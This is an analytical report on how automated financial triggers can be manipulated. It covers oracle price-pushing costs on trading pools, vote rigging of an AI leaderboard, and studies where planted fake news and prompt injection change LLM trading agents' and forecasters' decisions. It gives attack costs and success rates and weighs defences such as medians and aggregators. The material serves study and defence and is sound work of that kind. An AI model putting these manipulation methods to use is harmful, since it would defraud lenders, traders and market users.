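A pool holds two tokens and lets anyone swap one for the other. In the classic design, the product of the two quantities stays constant, and the price is their ratio. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and $400,000 in digital dollars, so one ether costs $400. If a trader adds $400,000, the pool has to pay out 500 ether to keep the product constant. It then holds 500 ether and $800,000, so one ether costs $1,600.

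A loan contract acts on this price because the collateral is the only protection against default. The borrower is anonymous and can't be pursued for the debt. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Vault as a credit instrument* that operators often can't step in during a crisis, because changes to a contract's settings only take effect after a fixed delay.

*ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) gives an example in which a contract requires collateral worth 150 percent of the loan, so a deposit of 375 ether at $400 supports a loan of $100,000. If the price is pushed to $1,600, the same deposit supports a loan of $400,000. The ether is really worth $150,000, so a borrower who never repays gains $250,000, minus the cost of pushing the price.

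Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give a formula for that cost. To multiply a pool's price by r, an attacker loses

y × f(r), where f(r) = √r + 1/√r − 2

and y is the value of the dollar side of the pool. Dividing the price by r costs the same. In the example, r is 4 and f(4) is 0.5, so the loss is $200,000. This matches the trade, in which the attacker paid $400,000 for ether worth $200,000. The push would still leave a profit of $50,000.

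Small pushes are much cheaper, since the loss is roughly y × ε²/4 for a small relative change ε. Suppose somebody else's loan has collateral worth 180 percent of the debt, and the contract sells the collateral once its value falls to 150 percent of the debt. To trigger the sale, the attacker has to lower the price from $400 to $333, which costs about $3,300 in this pool.

The formula assumes that the attacker keeps the overpriced ether. If they can sell it back to the pool before anyone else trades, they recover nearly everything except fees. Park and colleagues note that an attacker can combine the purchase, the loan and the resale in one indivisible transaction, so no one else can trade in between.

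A common remedy is the time-weighted average price, which averages the pool's price over a window such as ten minutes. A spike that starts and ends within one transaction adds nothing to this average because it has no duration. To raise the average, the attacker has to hold the price up while other traders buy ether elsewhere and sell it into the pool. If those traders restore the price every minute, the attacker has to double it ten times to double the ten-minute average, losing about $48,500 each time, or $485,000 in total. Doubling the price momentarily costs only about $48,500.

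This protection also delays the contract's response to real price changes. If ether falls from $400 to $200 and stays there, the ten-minute average is still $340 three minutes later. The contract would then lend $85,000 against 375 ether worth $75,000, so a real crash would affect the lender in the same way as an attack. A short window reduces the delay but makes the average easier to push. Park and colleagues blame a short window for the manipulation of the lending project Inverse Finance in April 2022. They also cite research showing that attackers can cut the cost of pushing even a long average by colluding with miners, who decide the order of transactions.

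Another remedy is to take the median of many independent price reports, as the oracle network Chainlink does. But Chainlink's operators had little reason to cover minor coins, whose prices are the cheapest to push, and the coin in the Inverse Finance attack had no Chainlink feed.

### When the median is the weaker choice

The median looked twice as hard to manipulate as the mean when the adversary paid per captured scorer. In trading pools, the attacker pays for how far each price moves, and the mean is harder to manipulate than the median when the push is small.

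Müller and colleagues consider several separate pools that trade the same token. Pool i has a dollar side worth yᵢ and a weight wᵢ in the combined price, with the weights adding up to 1. For a small relative push ε, the cheapest attack on the weighted mean costs about

(ε²/4) / Σ(wᵢ²/yᵢ)

while the cheapest attack on the weighted median costs

f(r) × (the smallest total depth of any group of pools with at least half the weight)

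where depth is the value of the dollar side. If the designer weights pools by depth, the small-push cost for the mean becomes ε²/4 times the depth of all the pools together. For the median, it can be as low as half of that. The reason is that a push on the mean is cheapest when the attacker spreads it over every pool, whereas the median gives way once half the weight has moved.

Applied to eleven equal pools with $100,000 each on the dollar side, their model gives these losses:

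| The combined price must rise by a factor of | Attacker's loss, mean | Attacker's loss, median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $2,500 | $1,400 |
| 2 | $133,000 | $73,000 |
| 4 | $390,000 | $300,000 |
| 10 | $810,000 | $890,000 |

The mean loses its advantage over the median in very large pushes. Once a pool's price has tripled, each further step costs the attacker less than the one before, so the attacker saves money by concentrating on one pool and raising its price extremely high. A neglected pool makes this worse. With two pools of $10,000 and $990,000, weighted by depth, an attacker can quadruple the mean for $154,000 by raising only the small pool's price, to about 300 times its original level. Quadrupling the median requires moving the large pool, which costs $495,000.

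Scores between 0 and 1 are safe from that last attack because they are capped. For these scores, the choice between mean and median depends on what the adversary's effort depends on. Somebody who owns a fake news site can make it report a catastrophe as easily as a mild problem, so their effort depends on the number of sources they need, and the median is the better defense. Somebody who has to persuade each model by degrees needs more effort the further the scores have to move, so the mean is better. Lifting the mean of 11 scores from 0.4 to 0.55 takes a total movement of 11 × 0.15 = 1.65, while lifting the median takes 6 × 0.15 = 0.9.

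Either way, the difference is about a factor of two, which is small compared with the drop from eleven scorers to an effective 1.4. In Müller and colleagues' model, the difference vanishes when traders can move freely between pools and equalize the pools' prices. The cost then depends only on the pools' total depth.

The result on weights also applies to scorers. If every source counts equally, an attacker can move the median by faking the cheapest half. Giving more weight to sources that are expensive to fake prevents this, but blockchains don't record the cost of faking a news site, so the weights would be guesses.

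Müller and colleagues also suggest a test for whether a feed is safe. Holding a push for as long as the system requires should cost far more than an attacker could earn from it.

### Mango Markets

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg exploited a large gap between those two amounts on Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes how he traded with himself to inflate the price of the platform's token, MNGO. This raised the value of his MNGO perpetuals, contracts that follow the token's price and never expire, and he used them as collateral to borrow about $110 million in crypto from the platform's users. Prosecutors say he never intended to repay it. He called what he did a "successful and legal trading strategy".

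A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge found no evidence that Mango required borrowers to promise repayment, since it had no terms of service and offered only a button marked "borrow". He also rejected the argument that pressing the button misrepresented the collateral's value, because the platform had measured that value itself.

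This reasoning is in tension with the Illinois ruling that a spoofer's order can deceive without an express false statement. If Subramanian's view prevails, manipulating a number that a system measures itself could be harder to prosecute as wire fraud than planting a false story.

The ruling does not make such pushes legal in general. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court gave no weight to Mango's code when it considered Eisenberg's alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms. The court judged that conduct by its effect on the wider market.

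In an appeal filing on 22 December 2025, prosecutors argued that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy. They also compared Mango's algorithm to the programs banks use to approve loans. That comparison matters beyond crypto because a rule that excuses deceiving Mango's software might also excuse deceiving a bank's.

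### The price of a fake source

A score built from public votes or posts has no pool to trade against, so the adversary's main expense is the accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated this expense for Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by letting visitors choose between two anonymous answers. An attacker first has to identify which model wrote which answer, which simple word counts could do with more than 95 percent accuracy. The attacker then votes whenever the target model appears.

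The researchers simulated the attack offline, using the site's past votes. Lifting the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes. The attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to get them, because the site picks models at random and most pairs did not include the target. Lifting the lowest-ranked model in the test by four places took only 381 votes, partly because it had few honest votes to outweigh. Their cost formula is

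(N / m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + one-time cost of identifying the models

where N is the number of actions and m is the number that one account can take. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, leaving the one-time cost of $440. If the site accepted only new prompts, each would cost the attacker about $2.20, and the 45,000 prompts would come to $99,000. A limit of 100 actions per account would require 450 accounts.

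The site already had some defences, including bot detection, and its operators knew of no actual attempt to manipulate the ranking. One proposed defence flags accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking exposed the second group, but gave everyone else a less accurate ranking.

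A trigger that reads recent posts is easier to outvote than a ranking built up over months. Suppose a company attracts 200 honest posts an hour, each scored 0.4, and the trigger takes the mean of the last ten minutes. The window holds about 33 honest posts, and eleven fake ones scored 1.0 bring the mean to 0.55. Over a full day, the adversary would need 1,600. With a median, they would need about as many fake posts as honest ones in either window. (Where votes are tokens, an attacker can even borrow them for a moment, as happened at the blockchain project Beanstalk.)

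This arithmetic is unnecessary for systems that depend on one source. The prediction market Polymarket reportedly settled bets on the temperature in Paris with a single weather sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. Euronews (2026) reports that the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April 2026 and crossed 22°C. It spiked again on 15 April, and according to DL News a handful of new accounts won large bets on those two days.

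Météo-France, the French weather agency, has confirmed that it filed a tampering complaint based on physical findings on an instrument and an analysis of the sensor's data. The complaint does not establish who interfered with the sensor or whether the bettors were involved. If the median of three stations' readings were used, a tamperer would have to reach two of the stations at about the same time.

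## How easily can the AI scores themselves be moved?

A fake news item costs little to publish, but it can set off a trigger only if it changes the answer of the model that reads it. Several teams have measured how often that happens, mostly with simulated traders and forecasters, and found success rates from 9 percent to nearly 100 percent. Differences in how systems combine their models explain part of that range.

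### One false item against one trading agent

Wang and Saxena ran the most detailed of these tests for *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Their trading agent calls GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, once per decision. They compared the agent's answers with and without planted text over about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, and counted any change in the action or number of shares as a success for the attacker. When they repeated decisions 150 times with no planted text, the answer never changed, so chance doesn't explain the results.

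Fabricated information changed 62 percent of decisions. Prompt injection, which plants instructions for the model in its input, changed 14 percent, or 16 percent excluding one of the four kinds of instruction, which concerned tools the agent did not have. The agent probably ignored most of the instructions because they had nothing to do with trading, whereas news of a scandal did. A model's resistance to planted instructions is therefore a poor guide to how it handles false news.

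The 62 percent is an average, and the rate ranged from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon. Much of the variation came from what the agent already planned to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91 percent of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12 percent when it had planned to buy, because the real indicators already supported the purchase. When the false news items imitated real types of event, 87 percent of the successful ones produced the trade that the news implied.

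In a smaller test on five stocks, an operator instruction to trade conservatively instead of aggressively cut the success rate from 70 to 28 percent. The drop came entirely from the three stocks that the agent would otherwise have left alone. For the two that it was about to buy, the success rate stayed at 70 percent.

Wang and Saxena cite a less successful attack, AutoRedTrader, a program that writes financial misinformation and improves it using the victim's reactions. It succeeded in about 27 percent of attempts on Bitcoin data.

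### Credibility cues

The wording of a false item could matter more than its claim. Wang and Saxena started with a false report of a chief executive's arrest that changed every decision. When they removed either the source or the signs of urgency, the success rate fell to zero, although the claimed event was the same. Calling the report unconfirmed cut success by 60 to 80 percent. They tested each version on only one company, with five repeats, so these cues may not be as decisive for other stocks.

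Real breaking news contains the same cues, so a filter can't rely on them. The agent did check whether a story was about the right company, and false items about a different company succeeded only 7 percent of the time.

AI forecasters, which read news and estimate the probability of an event, seem less sensitive to where a story comes from. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) labelled the same planted articles as coming from major news agencies, from obscure websites or from the outlets most common in their archive. The forecasts moved by almost the same amount under all three labels, between 0.212 and 0.215 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trading result may differ because Wang and Saxena changed words inside the claim, while Lu and Zhang changed a label on the article. Lu and Zhang's forecasters also worked from bullet-point summaries, which may have dropped the label.

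### Can ordinary news dilute a false item?

In a system that averages its inputs, a single false item should have almost no effect if there are enough ordinary ones. If 240 headlines each have a danger score of 0.4 and one false item scores 1.0, the mean is 0.402 and the median is still 0.4.

Wang and Saxena tested whether other news would dilute a false item by adding 12, 60, 120 or 240 headlines to the news about Apple, Google and Nvidia. The false item changed the decision in all 60 runs. A language model that reads the whole feed at once does not average the headlines, so one serious claim about a company can outweigh even a large amount of general commentary, which is the right behaviour if the claim is true. The test favoured the attacker, because the extra headlines were general remarks about the economy, drawn from a pool of twelve, and none contradicted the claim. In practice, a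 company would soon deny a false report of an arrest.

Some systems do average. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading system that combines two numbers for each stock:

score = w₁ × predicted price change + w₂ × average sentiment

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The system buys when the score rises above a threshold, bets on a fall when the score drops below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. The price prediction uses only past market data. The sentiment comes from FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, which rates each headline from −1 to 1. The system averages the ratings of a company's headlines for each day, then averages the daily results over the last seven days.

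In one study, an attacker alters a single day's headlines about one company in ways that people can't see, so that the model either fails to recognise the company or misreads the tone. On 1 August 2024, the attack on tone moved the mean score of nine Nvidia headlines from 0.50 to −0.89. A seven-day average reduces that drop of 1.39 to about 0.20, but the effect lasts for a week.

Without an attack, the system earned 19.2 percent over a 14-month test. Rizvani and colleagues simulated about 8,000 one-day attacks, which lowered this return by an average of 3.2 or 3.7 percentage points, depending on the method. The worst attack, on Tesla headlines, lowered it by 17.7 points. That loss is the total over the 14 months, although the paper calls it a loss of annual return. Another attack raised the return by 4.6 points.

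One day can have such a large effect because a changed trade also changes how much money is available for later trades. An attacker could not know in advance which day would be costly. The owner might not notice, since the system usually still made a profit.

This attacker needs more than a public account, such as a position at a publisher or control of the channel that delivers the headlines. Rizvani and colleagues also surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, and 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead a model into a wrong trade.

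Attackers do even better when they can study the model. Leippold and Turetken (*Battle of Transformers*, Swiss Finance Institute, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite financial sentences while keeping their meaning similar. With full access to the sentiment models FinBERT and FinGPT, they changed the predicted sentiment of a substantial share of sentences in three public datasets. Using a newer method, Liu, Li and colleagues (*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*) reached success rates of up to 93.4 percent on FinBERT. These results don't show how often an outsider who can't inspect the model would succeed, but anyone can download FinBERT, so a firm that uses it unchanged gives attackers this access.

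### Do newer models resist?

GPT-4o-mini is old by late 2026, so its failures may not carry over to current agents. Wang and Saxena reran five strong attacks on five stocks with two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the 2025 reasoning model GPT-5. The attacks changed 65 percent of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44 percent of GPT-4o's and 45 percent of GPT-5's.

The averages don't show GPT-5's greater resistance to false factual reports, which changed 43 percent of its decisions, compared with 93 percent of GPT-4o's and all of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-5 ignored the reports about two companies in which it held no position, and reversed its decisions on some of the companies it already owned. But a fake indicator panel fooled GPT-5 in 60 percent of cases and never fooled GPT-4o. Each model faced only 25 combinations of attack and stock, so the differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could easily be specific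 to this sample.

These tests may understate the problem because the researchers labeled each false item as adversarial. When they instead placed the items at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines, four models from three companies changed between 46 and 72 percent of their decisions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed none of its decisions with the label and 46 percent without it. Some of that increase may come from the item's new position in the feed.

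Wang and Saxena did not test the largest models of 2026. They argue that retail traders need quick, cheap models because news loses its value within minutes. This argument is weaker for an agent that trades once a day, as theirs does.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave a fabricated article to five models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and asked for stock forecasts. Depending on the model, 75 to 97 percent of the forecasts that had pointed the other way moved to the article's side. Running the stock forecasts again without the article reversed 17 percent of them. On questions from prediction markets, 73 to 77 percent of opposing forecasts moved to the article's side across the four models tested.

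Zhang and Stadie also tested whether any extra news item would have the same effect as a fabricated one, which the trading study did not check. A fabricated article changed 64 percent of stock decisions, and a genuine one in the same position changed 22 percent. So some of the effect comes from adding any new article, but most of it comes from the false claim.

The models could not reliably tell fabricated articles from genuine ones. When shown one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, four models flagged 98 percent of the fabricated articles but also 46 percent of the genuine ones. A model's training data doesn't cover events that happened after its training, so it has little basis for telling true news about them from invented news.

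This may explain why stronger models help against some attacks and not others. In the system built by Rizvani and colleagues, altered company names changed the 14-month return by an average of 4.5 points with FinBERT but only 0.5 points with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. An altered name leaves a trace in the text that a good enough model can find, but a well-written false report may not.

### Why an aggregator helped and a debate did not

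Many trading systems split the work among several language models, which together might catch what one model misses. Wang and Saxena gave three such teams five kinds of false item across eight stocks. Each team passed its findings to the same final trader.

| Design | How it works | Decisions changed | Compared with the team's own normal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and decides | 75% | – |
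| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader | 28% | 31% |
| Aggregator | Three analysts report separately to an aggregator, who reports to the trader | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views over two rounds, then the trader reads the record | 74% | 84% |

The last column corrects for teams that could look safe just because they trade less than a single agent. The correction barely changes the aggregator's result and makes the debate look worse.

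In the aggregator design, separate analysts cover the company's fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment. When a false report of an arrest arrives alongside other assessments that give no sign of trouble, the aggregator writes a hedged summary and the trader declines to act on it. The false story appeared in some analyst's or evaluator's output in every run of all three designs, so the protection came from how the trader treated it.

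During a debate, the analysts read each other's views and converge on the story. The trader then sees three analysts agree, but their agreement adds no evidence if they all relied on the same report. Suppose the odds that a chief executive was arrested last night are 1 to 1,000 before any news, and a report of an arrest is 100 times as likely to appear if it happened as if it didn't. One report raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. If three journalists each checked the facts separately and reported an arrest, their reports would multiply the odds by 100 three times, to 1,000 to 1. If three analysts read the same report, the odds stay at 1 to 10, however confidently they agree.

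One person can write several posts in the same feed, or a single post claiming that many sources agree. Posts making that claim changed 62 percent of GPT-4o-mini's decisions in the main test, but none of GPT-4o's in the smaller one. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend acting on a claim only when a second, independent source from a separate feed corroborates it, though they did not test this.

The aggregator's analysts also read a single feed, so its 9 percent comes from weighing an alarming claim against other kinds of information, such as prices, rather than from independent sources. This could be a disadvantage when the news is true, because a real arrest would also reach the feed before it showed up in any indicator. The researchers did not test whether the aggregator design reacts to genuine breaking news. With no attack, the aggregator traded only one of the eight stocks, the same rate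 as the single agent.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) tested four team structures against attackers who plant web content and against stronger attackers who tamper with the instructions of an agent inside the team. According to Wang and Saxena, it concluded that no structure is inherently robust. An honest aggregator can't help much if the attacker controls the later agent that makes the final decision.

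### Forecasters that combine many answers

Forecasting systems are a cleaner test of aggregation because they often combine their answers with an explicit mean or median. Lu and Zhang built three forecasters on small open models, and each forecaster takes the median of five estimates. They tested the forecasters on 500 questions with known outcomes, using an archive of 17.4 million news articles to which they added articles written by a language model.

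One planted article moved 56 percent of the eligible forecasts across the 50 percent line, and ten moved 89 percent. The forecasts were also unstable without planted articles. Running the same forecaster again flipped 12 percent of them, and adding five balanced articles on the topic flipped up to 32 percent. Five planted articles flipped 41 to 54 percentage points more than balanced articles did.

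Taking the median of five estimates gave little protection because all five used the same articles. Stricter selection of articles didn't help either. The forecasters rated planted articles as more relevant than genuine ones (5.8 versus 3.4 out of 6) because the planted ones addressed the question directly. When one forecaster kept only its five most relevant articles, an average of 3.7 of them were planted.

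Lu and Zhang then made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. One planted article now flipped 18 percent of the median forecasts, close to the level of random variation. Five planted articles, which supplied five of the roughly seven separate forecasts, flipped 52 percent. This matches the expected behavior of a median, which resists manipulation until the adversary controls about half of the scorers.

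Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, combines ten agents and a supervisor. The other system, based on xAI's Grok, takes the mean of eight forecasts. Because the agents search widely, at least one of them found the planted article in about 90 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent for a forecaster that searched once.

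The article affected the full AIA system less than a single forecaster, but averaging across agents contributed little to the difference. After reading the article, a single forecaster changed 60 percent of its decisions, an individual AIA agent 39 percent and the full system 34 percent. Most of the improvement came from each agent reading about 22 passages instead of five. The choice of model mattered more. When the AIA system ran on Grok 4.20, 96 percent of opposing forecasts moved to the article's side.

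The AIA supervisor resembles Wang and Saxena's aggregator, but it protected the system much less. In 29 percent of attacked runs, it noted that the story rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. Its own forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, so these doubts usually changed nothing. In the trading team, by contrast, the aggregator passed its hedged summary straight to the trader.

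When Zhang and Stadie planted a second news article with the opposite claim, the share of forecasts that followed the first fell from 86 to 44 percent. But the models still gave confident forecasts, so the conflict would rarely have sent a decision to a human reviewer.

A stronger defence is to divide the archive into eight parts, have each of eight runs read only its own part, and take the median. One planted article can then reach only one run. The division cut the share of reversed forecasts from 82 to 14 percent, but four differently written articles about the same false event raised it to 38 percent. It also reduced the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third, since a true story that only one outlet has reported also sits in just one part. Operators can't use this defence for systems that search the open web, because they can only divide an archive they control.

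Operators would also struggle to notice such an attack from overall accuracy. The attacked stock forecasts were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without an attack. Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when the planted article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it pointed the right way. The attacker guessed the direction correctly about half the time, so the losses and gains roughly cancelled out in the average.

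### What a changed decision is worth

An attacker who changes an agent's trade may make little money from it. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices with an agent that had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow as much again. A false news item made it commit about $16,000 in the direction the attacker chose. On average, one such trade changed the account's final value by only $30 or $125, depending on whether the false news was good or bad. They estimate that the order itself would move the price enough to cost the agent $5 to $20, which is a rough guide to what someone trading ahead of one agent could capture. That amount would grow with the number of agents that read the same post.

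Repeated false news had larger but less predictable effects. The attacker controlled the trades, but whether they lost money depended on the market. A campaign of good news left the average account $1,309 better off than without an attack because prices were rising, while a campaign of bad news left it $309 worse off.

An attacker who trades can also learn this kind of manipulation by trial and error. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, simulated a trader whose only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio. It could buy, sell and choose a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, for social media posts written by a language model. A second simulated trader rated the mood of the posts it saw about once a minute and traded accordingly. Nobody told the first trader what its mood setting did, but it learned to use the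 setting to increase its profit.

Across nine stocks, its average daily profit rose by 50 percent, from about $533 to $803. The trader that followed the posts lost 14 percent more, but that was only a rise from about $17 to $20 a day. Most of the gain must therefore have come from elsewhere, and the rest of the market was replayed historical orders, which can't react to anything. Profits also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of $1,300 to $2,700 for seven of the nine stocks, so some of the 50 percent may be chance. The trader that followed the posts used a fixed rule and could not learn to distrust them, as a person who kept losing money might.

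## How does a short push grow into a large move?

A false post that changes one agent's trade usually costs that agent's owner little. It does wider damage only if the trade moves a price or score that other systems read and react to.

Call that number g. It is the further movement that each unit of movement causes. If a push lowers a price by x, the first reactions lower it by another gx, the reactions to those lower it by g²x, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total settles at

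x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

| g | Final move, as a multiple of the push | Rounds of reaction before 90 percent of it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 | no limit | – |

When g = 1, every round is as large as the original push, so in theory the fall never ends. Real falls end because sellers run out of assets to sell, bargain hunters arrive, or an exchange stops trading.

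The multiple rises steeply as g approaches 1. Suppose each copy of some trading system adds 0.01 to g. Then 50 copies double the size of a push, 80 multiply it by five, and 90 multiply it by ten. A market can therefore gain many automated sellers with little visible change, then become fragile when a few more are added.

The length of a round also determines how long people have to respond. At g = 0.9, most of the move takes 21 rounds. If a round takes a day, a company has three weeks to deny a false story, but if a round takes a second, most of the fall happens in 21 seconds, before anyone has checked the story.

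The 400 simulated trading agents described earlier drove a price down 9.6 to 11.1 percent on true news that justified an 8 percent drop. If feedback caused all of the excess, g was a modest 0.17 to 0.28. In a real market g changes by the minute, because the same sale moves the price further when fewer buyers are waiting.

### The program that watched volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the American fund company Waddell & Reed sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the regulator of American futures markets, reconstructed the sale in a joint report that year. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's central passages in *The Flash Crash*.

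A program started selling at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, targeting 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no price limit or deadline. Such a target is reasonable because a busy market usually has many buyers and can absorb a large order. But volume counts every trade, whether or not the buyer means to keep what they bought.

Some early buyers meant to keep the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Many were high-frequency traders, who buy and sell within seconds and try to hold very little. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the combined selling lowered the futures price by about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44. Then the high-frequency traders began trading contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13,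 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200.

Those figures imply a total volume of about 55,000 contracts in that interval. Nine percent of that is roughly 5,000, so the rule would have required selling about 25 times as many contracts as the fast traders had kept.

Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale. The program responds by selling another 0.09k contracts, so g in the feedback formula is 0.09k for its rate of selling. If the first buyer keeps the contract, k is 1 and g is a harmless 0.09. If the contract changes hands eleven times, g is 0.99, and the program's own sales generate almost enough volume to keep it selling at the same rate. These values of k are invented, but the 9 percent rule is real. The staffs' account describes roughly this process,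 in which volume rose and the program sold faster. Volume stood in for the presence of buyers, but it was growing because of the program's reaction to it while buyers were leaving.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day. Trading paused for five seconds at that moment, and the futures price then began to rise.

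Many individual shares kept falling. Retail customers had placed stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. The decline triggered these orders when hardly anyone was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

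### Who or what caused the 2010 crash?

The exchange's operator, CME, rejected the staffs' emphasis on one seller. In a response quoted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it described the orders as legitimate hedging that made up 1.3 percent of the day's 5.7 million contracts, and less than 9 percent of volume while the program was running. The sale was lawful, and prices had been falling before it began. But the comparison with volume is a weak defence, because the program also measured its sales against volume. Fast traders passing contracts back and forth raised the volume, which made the sale look smaller, but they did not add buyers willing to hold the contracts.

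It is also unclear how aggressively the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data company Nanex believed the program never sold at the prices buyers were already offering, and only waited for buyers to accept its price. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists who had the fund's trading data, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

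Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the accounts on both sides. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they classed 16 that traded constantly and held little as high-frequency traders. This group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and a larger group of slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. Yet in the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Traders who could offset the risk by selling shares bought most of the excess.

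The 16 accounts followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Just before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. In an early draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The same pattern can make a crash worse because passing a contract on within seconds is harmless only while a long-term buyer is waiting at the end of the chain.

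This study shows who traded and how much each group could absorb. It has no data on orders that never traded, so it can't test whether spoofing mattered. Its statistics show how holdings and prices moved together, but not which caused which. The staffs' report drew on a preliminary version of this study, so their agreement should count for less than that of two separate investigations.

The case against Navinder Sarao, a London trader convicted of spoofing for his layered sell orders, concerns those untraded orders. In its charges, the CFTC (2015) said his program had kept close to $200 million of sell orders in the book for over two hours before the plunge. According to BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, the first batch that day consisted of four orders totalling 2,100 contracts, starting three price steps above the best offer and worth about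 $122 million at the prices listed.

Sarao later admitted the allegations. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports the court's findings that on 6 May his program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes, changed its orders over 81,000 times, and traded only 81 contracts. The orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book, and the court found that they contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. Regulators had already concluded that this imbalance contributed to a loss of buyers, which contributed to the crash. Only the first of these three links concerns Sarao's own orders. His admission in the settlement can establish what he did and intended, but he had no special knowledge of how other people's programs responded.

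Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, tested whether orders like Sarao's could move prices. They rebuilt the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond, ten price levels deep on each side, and found a growing surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the market, where Sarao kept his orders. On a range of sample days, surpluses that far from the market had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, and found the staffs' account of a large seller in a nervous market consistent with the data.

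The timing also weakens the charge. Sarao's program cancelled its sell orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern, and the steep fall began at about 2:42, so the orders could have contributed only by driving buyers away earlier. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, because nobody outside the trading firms knows which programs used data from that deep in the order book, and nobody can test what would have happened that day without him.

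Aldrich and colleagues also found a pattern that neither explanation accounts for, though they called the finding preliminary. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, began arriving late as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labelling the reports as delayed, and the recovery began right afterwards. Traders may have left because they no longer trusted their price data, or heavy trading may simply have delayed the reports.

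Sarao manipulated the market on 6 May 2010, but the evidence that he caused the crash is thin. The program that sold 75,000 contracts was not manipulative. Sarao's sentencing judge still spoke of the danger he had posed to the global economy, and BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* called his role in the crash a matter of considerable debate.

Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if his orders finally set off the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. An adversary who wants to cause a crash has the same difficulty, because the multiple depends on g, which can't be observed from outside until the fall has started.

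### False news that people corrected within minutes

The Emulex hoax of 2000 and the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 were both deliberate, and they show how much a lie can move a price in a few minutes. Though well known, they are limited evidence about feedback, because part of each fall was a sensible response to the news as reported.

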